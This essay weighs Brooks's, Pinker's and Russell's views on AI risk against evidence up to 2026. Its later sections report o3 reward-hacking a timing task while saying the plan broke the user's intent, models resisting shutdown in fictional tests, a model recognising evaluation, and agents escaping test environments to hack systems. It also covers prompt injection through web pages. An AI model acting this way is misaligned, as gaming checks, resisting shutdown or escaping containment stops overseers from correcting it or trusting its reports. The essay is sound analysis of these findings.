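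One problem is that programmers stopped behaving like engineers. For fifty years the capability of computers doubled about every two years. Companies raced to exploit this growth and abandoned the care and certification that other engineers take for granted. Their haste was especially dangerous because von Neumann's design keeps a program's instructions and data in the same memory. If a programmer leaves room for a name of 20 characters and an attacker types in 2,000, the excess can spill into the memory that holds the instructions. An attacker who chooses those characters carefully can make the machine run them as instructions.

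Brooks calls this a buffer overrun and compares it to a biological virus, which injects DNA that the cell blindly translates into proteins. He says electricity, gas, trains, aircraft, banking, retirement accounts, and voting run on software open to such attacks. He worries about attacks from freelance criminals and hostile states, and did not expect a fix soon.

Programs also began to keep information from one request to the next. In the older picture, a computer answers a question and is finished. Brooks asks the reader to imagine a browser that fetches two web pages in turn and keeps a record of both requests. It finds a correlation between the pages, updates its model of the user and sends the model to the company that made the browser. One such record is worth little, but companies can combine it with social media posts, payments, the time someone lingers over an advertisement and the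 places their phone has been. They then make money from what they infer. Users have technically agreed to this without knowing it, in terms of service that give away rights nobody would concede to another person face to face. Some governments use the same kind of data to suppress dissent.

Brooks and Pinker disagree here, since Pinker wrote that advances in the internet or AI did not worry him. Their remedies are more alike. Brooks says getting out of the mess will take engineering, legislation and moral leadership, and he puts moral leadership first. Legislation and moral leadership are examples of what Pinker means by institutions and norms.

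Brooks's worry about security looks better founded in 2026 than it did in 2019. After an OpenAI agent breached a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance program, *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (Korman, 2026) argued that the real danger from AI is mundane, and that the labs are making it worse by fixating on a coming machine god. The breach fits Brooks's account of insecure public systems, but it fits his list of attackers less well because the intruder was an AI agent. Language models have also brought back the flaw he described in von Neumann's design. A model reads its instructions and its data as a single stream of text, so an attacker can hide an order in a web page that the model was only supposed to summarize. Programs that remember now include many chatbots, which keep notes on their users between conversations, and people tell them things they would not type into a search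 engine.

### Brooks on the paper-clip machine

Brooks discussed runaway objectives in an earlier essay on the seven deadly sins of predicting the future of AI, which Russell quotes in a footnote to his chapter. Brooks (2017) listed misaligned values third among four AI scenarios that people get wrong. The others were machines with general intelligence, machines that improve themselves beyond all prediction, and machines that come to hate people.

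Brooks allows that mild versions of misalignment might be real. His example is that after he buys an airline ticket, web pages start showing him advertisements for tickets to the same city. He blames a poorly designed evaluation function, which is close to what Russell would say, but he disagrees with Russell that a very capable machine could have the same defect. He quotes an unnamed author who imagined a machine inventing incredible technologies to turn the universe into paper clips, and answers, "Well, no." He says a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal humans gave it would understand the problems it was causing them. Pinker makes the same argument about the brilliant and stupid machine in his chapter, published more than a year later. Brooks says the unnamed author also wants mathematical proofs that AI systems share human goals, which fits Russell, who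 has long called for "provably beneficial" AI.

Brooks thought such proofs a vain hope, since large teams working for years could not prove even a 1,000-line program safe from hackers. He added that people had lived with horses for thousands of years, although horses are strong and have desires of their own, and no theorem guarantees how they will behave. The comparison is appealing but limited, because horses do not plan better than their owners.

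He marked five of his seven errors as contributing to the fear of misaligned values:

- People overestimate a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Brooks thought both would probably be true of AI.
- They treat distant technology as magic. Isaac Newton, shown an iPhone, would not guess that it needed charging, and people who imagine future AI likewise forget that it will have limits.
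- They infer general competence from one performance. Someone who labels a photograph "people playing Frisbee" can also say whether a Frisbee is edible, but the labeling software of 2017 could not.
- They imagine, as Hollywood does, that one invention arrives in an otherwise unchanged world. Brooks expected people to meet belligerent machines before evil ones, and grumpy and annoying machines before those, and to adapt along the way.
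- They expect new technology to spread at the speed of a website update. Brand-new factories still use controllers that imitate the electrical relays they replaced in 1968, so a paper-clip machine would need people to see to its wiring for decades.

The Frisbee point has dated the most, along with his remark that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. The point about wiring still holds for factories and robots, but it is much less reassuring about software agents, which can act on anything connected to a network without any physical rewiring. The Hollywood point has held up rather well, since people have encountered deceptive models, such as the one OpenAI scrapped, before anything that could take over the world.

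### What the two men say now

Brooks grades his own forecasts every New Year's Day. In the latest scorecard, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he judged that his dated predictions from 2018 had held up pretty well and that he had been, if anything, a little too optimistic. He had predicted that the next big thing in AI would arrive no earlier than 2023 and that its key paper already existed. Both predictions were right, but he admits he had no idea the next big thing would be large language models.

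He is now concerned that companies will deploy language models without enough control. He writes that a language model gives something that sounds like an answer, which is different from giving an accurate one. When he asked ChatGPT how to adapt a compiler to Apple's M1 chip, it gave detailed instructions for library calls that did not exist. He predicts that over the decade to 2036, useful models will have to explain which data led to which output, and that companies will surround them with mechanisms to keep them "boxed in". He thinks these mechanisms help, but that more training does not necessarily do so. He saw real progress in coding assistants, which he called a high-impact but narrow field.

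The mathematics of the following autumn partly supports him, because a proof checker is an excellent box that rejects any proof that sounds right but isn't valid. But "narrow" is no longer a good word for systems that can do a day or more of a programmer's work.

The scorecard also describes a case of hidden human labor. During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis came to more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. The cars sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go, the requests piled up, and stationary taxis blocked intersections. Brooks took this as a sign of how much human help such cars still need. He is harsher about humanoid robots, and expects walking ones to remain unsafe to stand near beyond 2036 unless someone invents new mechanical systems for them. In mid-2026, he retired his long tables of dated forecasts but promised to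 continue the yearly reviews (Brooks, 2026, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*).

Pinker has become more involved in the argument over AI doom, but his tone has changed less than the technology has. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) printed his complaint that discussions of the AI threat were "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology and real AI. In September 2026 Alexander challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, saying that such debates are a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. He grants that the dangers of AI are real but stands by his claim that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous, "beginning with the AI paperclip maximiser". He also repeats his 2019 view that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the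 world only by observation and experiment.

Pinker returned to the subject on November 23 in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), where he separates AI safety, which he favors, from AI doom. His main target is *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Pinker calls such estimates "moods with decimal points", according to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire in the novelist's voice. He questioned them again on November 27 on a podcast, Shermer's *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (2026).

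Robbins's humorous account is useful for showing how much the two sides now agree. Pinker and Alexander both think AI is dangerous and should be regulated, and neither wants to ban it. The safeguards Pinker lists include legal liability for harm. He is still reassured that AI depends on people for chips and electricity, a point he made in 2019 by comparing AI to a brain in a vat. Alexander expects people to hand over control of both themselves.

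## Where the two sides disagree, and the evidence on each point

Pinker declined to debate Alexander in 2026, but he had debated Russell for almost two hours on a podcast in June 2020. *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat* (2020) is the transcript from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies.

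Russell and Pinker agreed on more than their essays suggest. Russell thought deep learning, the method of training large neural networks on examples, would reach a limit unless researchers combined it with older ideas. He said he just smiled when people proposed to surpass human intelligence by making the networks a thousand times bigger. Pinker thought deep learning had already reached a limit in some ways. Both men underestimated the method, so neither can claim to have predicted the AI of 2026.

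Russell also said he didn't find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He expected early warnings, after which people would either learn to make the machines provably safe or severely restrict further development. So in 2020 the two of them disagreed more about what to do than about what would happen. Russell compared them to people who both forecast a sunny day but disagree on "how to make sure that it's sunny".

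### Does a capable machine come with sensible goals?

Pinker mainly argued that even stupid artifacts serve several goals at once. Engineers design a car to get from A to B quickly, but they also give it brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter. He agreed that a powerful optimizer with a single goal would be a menace, but thought such a machine would be "self-evidently unintelligent".

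Russell replied that the number of goals makes no difference. A machine with many goals needs a way to trade them off, which lets it rank any possible future against any other. Its goals therefore amount to a single objective, and that objective is wrong if it omits something people care about. For example, lists of human values never include the color of the sky because nobody is proposing to change it, but people would be very upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes.

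A small example shows why adding goals doesn't fix this. Suppose a planning system divides 100 acres among houses, farms and woodland, and people value each use at the square root of its acreage. The best plan gives each use a third of the land, for a total value of about 17.3. If the designers forget woodland, the system gives 50 acres each to houses and farms, and the total falls to 14.1, a loss of less than a fifth. The loss would be far larger if the town got its drinking water from the woodland. Adding schools and roads to the list would change the division, but woodland would still get nothing.

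Pinker's car example supports both sides. American carmakers did not widely fit catalytic converters until 1975, after decades of smog. Engineers eventually made cleaner exhaust a goal, as Pinker would expect, but they had left it out for most of the car's history.

Pinker objected that the frightening stories all involve a single goal. Russell called this a red herring and invited him to write down the correct objective in his next paper. Pinker's better answer was that people should build tools for specific problems and not give power to any general goal-driven system. That would avoid the danger, but Pinker thereby conceded that such a system would be dangerous, and companies now sell general-purpose agents.

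Russell and Pinker were also using "intelligent" differently. Russell complained that Pinker used it to mean behaving as we would wish. But Pinker's distinction between intelligence and motive comes from David Hume, who held that reason cannot choose our ultimate goals. If intelligence doesn't supply goals, a very intelligent machine can have a terrible goal.

Brooks claimed that a program clever enough to subvert society would understand the harm it was doing. Russell replied that understanding harm is different from caring about it, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article based on his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. If the best plan for achieving a machine's goals hurts people, the goals must have left out something those people value. The machine may know it is causing problems, but "they are none of its concern." Getting better at a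 task doesn't give a machine new goals. For example, a self-driving car that becomes a better driver won't start refusing to go to addresses with numbers divisible by 17.

Russell's anthology essay, in the manuscript on Epstein Exposed, makes the same point with chess. Nobody could discover the goal of checkmate by examining the board and pieces, because the same set can be used to play suicide chess, which has a different goal. Similarly, a planet covered in paper clips would be a tragedy for people but good for an iron-eating bacterium.

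Russell's reply answers Brooks's claim as a matter of logic. But Brooks also meant that people would never get as far as building such a program, and the reply doesn't address that. Whether Brooks is right about this depends on whether people would notice and fix the failures of earlier, weaker programs.

Some skeptics deny that "smarter than humans" means anything. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so nobody can rank minds on a single scale. In the debate, Pinker similarly doubted that one could compare a squirrel with a human and then imagine "even more of that". Russell answered in his essay that "smarter than gorillas" would then be meaningless too, and gorillas would have nothing to fear from humans. In his 2019 article he added that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, but that this hasn't protected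 them from people.

The gorilla reply shows that one species can endanger another without beating it at everything, but not that anyone can build a machine with the abilities that matter. To argue that this is possible, Russell started from Go, where machines already beat people, and listed what makes it easier than life: the whole board is visible, the rules are known, and a game lasts only a few hundred moves. Researchers try to remove such restrictions one at a time. If they could remove them all without making the machine's decisions worse, it would make superhuman decisions in the real world.

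In 2020 this debate was mostly about hypothetical machines, but METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported on real ones. The evaluators gave language models programming tasks with automatic scoring and found that some cheated to get high scores. OpenAI's o3 model, asked to write a fast program, found the answer that the scoring system had already calculated, returned it, and disabled part of the timing. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, it answered "no" each time.

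Unlike earlier programs that exploited their scores, which had no representation of what their designers wanted, o3 could state what the user wanted and still did something else. This is the gap Russell described between understanding what people want and caring about it. It also counts against Pinker's argument that a brilliant machine would not misread a request, because o3 did not misread the user's request.

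Instructing o3 not to cheat hardly helped. METR tried several such instructions, 20 times each, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, gives a cheating rate of 80 percent with the original prompt and 95 percent with a request to use only methods the designer likely intended. The difference is three runs out of 20, too few to show that the request increased cheating.

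Across METR's broader set of tasks, o3 cheated in only 0.7 percent of runs, although METR may have missed some cases. METR called the behavior relatively benign because it was easy to spot and the model openly described what it was doing. The models may also have treated the tasks as a game in which unusual solutions were welcome. However, human testers had the same chance to cheat and could earn money from a high score, and METR knew of only one who had done anything similar.

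Better training can change this sort of behavior. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained older versions of Anthropic's Claude to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. On a test that put the models themselves in fictional dilemmas, misbehavior fell to about zero. The training was quite different from the test, so the models had apparently learned something more general than a list of right answers. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the score but didn't improve behavior in separate audits. *AI Safety at the Frontier* points out that this makes the test less informative.

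Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compared two models, one trained partway through its development on documents about well-behaved AI and the other on documents about badly behaved AI. They scored about the same on realistic tests of chatbots and agents. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

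If sensible goals came with intelligence, the choice of training method would not matter this much. But these models don't fit Russell's account perfectly either. He imagined designers writing down an objective and leaving something out. Developers instead train a language model in several stages and then have to find out what goals, if any, it has picked up.

### Will a machine protect itself?

Pinker called the argument for self-preservation as a subgoal fallacious, because intelligent systems don't have to seek their own survival. His iPhone does nothing to stop him dropping it in a toilet or letting its battery run down. A company could program a phone to whine and refuse to work as it lost power, but nobody would buy it. A honeybee dies after it stings someone, because it evolved to protect the colony and not itself.

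Omohundro's argument about self-preservation applies only to machines that can reason about being switched off, which an iPhone can't do. He never said that all complex systems try to preserve themselves. The bee fits his argument quite well, because it gives up its life when that serves the colony, and in most other situations it serves the colony by staying alive.

Russell's version is too broad, though. In his 2019 article, he wrote that a machine will acquire self-preservation as a subgoal of any objective people give it. But a machine whose objective is to finish one job and then switch itself off has no reason to stay on once the job is done. His own off-switch game also describes a machine that does not disable its off switch because it is unsure what people want.

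Pinker's strongest point in his reply is his remark about the phone nobody would buy. Companies want to sell machines that obey, and customers will reject those that don't. But this market pressure works only if customers can see the fault. A phone that whined would annoy its owner every day, while a machine that resisted shutdown only when it had something important to finish might seem obedient for years.

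In 2025, researchers found that leading AI models sometimes took harmful actions to avoid shutdown in fictional scenarios. A common reply is that unclear instructions explain these results. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* casts some doubt on whether they fully do. Across four scenarios, two of them about shutdown, o3 often gamed its task even when the instructions forbade it.

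Skeptics can also point to Anthropic's reason for running its best-known exercise of this kind. A member of the company's alignment team said the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers", in a remark the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog in March 2026. This is a good reason not to treat the scenarios as typical, but it doesn't explain away what the models did.

The cause of the behavior matters more for Omohundro's argument. According to *How Anthropic aligns its models*, the company traced the behavior to the pre-trained model, not to faulty rewards in later training. Pre-training teaches a model to predict text, most of it written by people. A model may therefore resist shutdown because characters in its training data would, not because it has calculated that it must stay on to reach an objective. If so, the tests support Russell's prediction more than his explanation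 for it.

That explanation would not support Pinker's argument much, because a model that learns from human writing can pick up human patterns of behavior without having evolved, even if nobody intended it to.

### Will testing and institutions catch the failures?

Pinker said engineers should "test the living daylights" out of any system before giving it control over anything. Russell answered with the example of Intel's Pentium chip, which Intel tested on billions of calculations without finding an error in division (Russell misremembered it as multiplication). Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification, would have caught it. Testing a powerful AI is much harder, because engineers have to consider everything it might do in the world as well as what happens inside it.

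Pinker argued that if the world is too complicated for engineers to foresee every failure, it is also too complicated for a machine to foresee everything people might do to stop it. This is a fair objection to stories in which the machine's plans always work. But the machine's task is easier, because it needs to find only one plan that works, while the engineers need to rule out every harmful one.

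Russell's other example came from an exchange on Facebook with Yann LeCun, then the company's leading AI scientist. LeCun told him there was no real risk, because only very stupid people would give a powerful system the wrong objective and then release it worldwide. When Russell asked about maximizing clicks, LeCun said Facebook had stopped doing that years earlier because it was the wrong objective. So Facebook had made the mistake that LeCun thought only stupid people would make. The company corrected it, as Pinker would expect, but only after using the objective on an enormous number of people.

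Russell then borrowed an idea from Danny Hillis, a computer scientist who also wrote for the anthology. Hillis treats a corporation as a kind of algorithm. On this view, the fossil-fuel industry has been maximizing profit at the expense of the climate, and it has outwitted everyone who tried to stop it. Pinker offered the simpler explanation that people like energy and nobody has had to pay for the damage. His explanation is probably better, but it still reflects poorly on institutions, which are responsible for making polluters pay.

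They also disagreed about what a safety culture is. Russell said that besides testing things and learning from accidents, as Pinker recommended, people have to point out how a design could fail before it does. He said a nuclear engineer who asks what would happen if a reactor's molten sodium touched water is not a prophet of doom. In his article he applied this to AI, writing that "the standard model is the failure mode."

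Pinker accepted the general point and said he had perhaps "overestimated the common sense of the AI community". But he thought the example of a machine giving everyone tumors to cure cancer was too far-fetched to help engineers with real systems. Russell replied that such examples show why each simple-sounding objective fails, much as philosophers use strange cases to test a definition of the good.

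Intel's chips do the same arithmetic in the laboratory as in an office, but an AI model may behave differently if it realizes it is being tested. When Anthropic later tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behavior, it found none, but *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* explains that the model had realized when it was being tested. *Returning to ARC* says that even people who are optimistic about monitoring expect it to fail once humans cannot recognize malicious behavior when someone points it out to them, and that nobody knows when that will be. Pinker's method of learning from accidents depends on people recognizing that an accident has happened.

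Outside scrutiny has improved. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents working inside the companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge. Pinker and Russell could both welcome rival companies' giving the same inspector access, but the result would hardly please Russell.

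By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December, Reuters reported that month, citing Bloomberg. Some lawyers think the EU's AI Act exempts such research, The Next Web reported in October. In the United States, six companies including Anthropic and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

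Pinker can say that this is how a safety culture works, because companies reported their failures and governments responded before anything catastrophic happened. Russell can say that these failures happened during testing, which was supposed to come before the danger, and that engineers can't safely test a machine if it can reach the outside world from inside the test. Brooks can add that the agents could hack these systems only because the systems were insecure.

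Russell also predicted early warnings, and these events look like examples. But he expected people to respond with very strong restrictions or a real solution, and hiring auditors is neither. The events support Pinker's view that institutions do react, and Russell's view that testing can't be relied on to keep a dangerous machine contained. It is too early to know whether the investigations and audits will prevent another escape.

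### The cost of worrying

Pinker also rejected the argument that even a tiny chance of human extinction deserves a great deal of effort because extinction would be almost infinitely bad. He said the same reasoning would require precautions against the evolution of toxic killer gerbils. This objection would hold even if some of Russell's fears were reasonable. He would rather have clever people work on climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and Alzheimer's disease. Physics Today's *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, a review of *Human Compatible*, similarly asked whether superintelligence deserves so much attention when humanity is making enough trouble for itself.

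Russell asked whether Pinker would still dismiss the gerbils if people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year to breed them. This is a good reply, because Russell was worried about something that companies were deliberately trying to build. His argument never relied on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous harm. The reply doesn't show how much effort the problem deserves, but Russell was not asking anyone to stop working on climate change. He wanted AI researchers to take precautions, as biologists had when they considered how to keep synthetic biology from creating new diseases.

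Pinker and Russell both use nuclear power to support their case. Pinker thinks exaggerated fear kept other countries from building reactors as France did, leaving them to burn fossil fuels that kill far more people. Russell blames the accidents that caused the fear. In his 2019 article, he notes that the world added only about a tenth as much new nuclear capacity per year between 1991 and 2010 as it had just before Chernobyl. Pinker may be right that the public overreacted, but the risk of overreaction gives the builders of a useful technology another reason to prevent the first accident.
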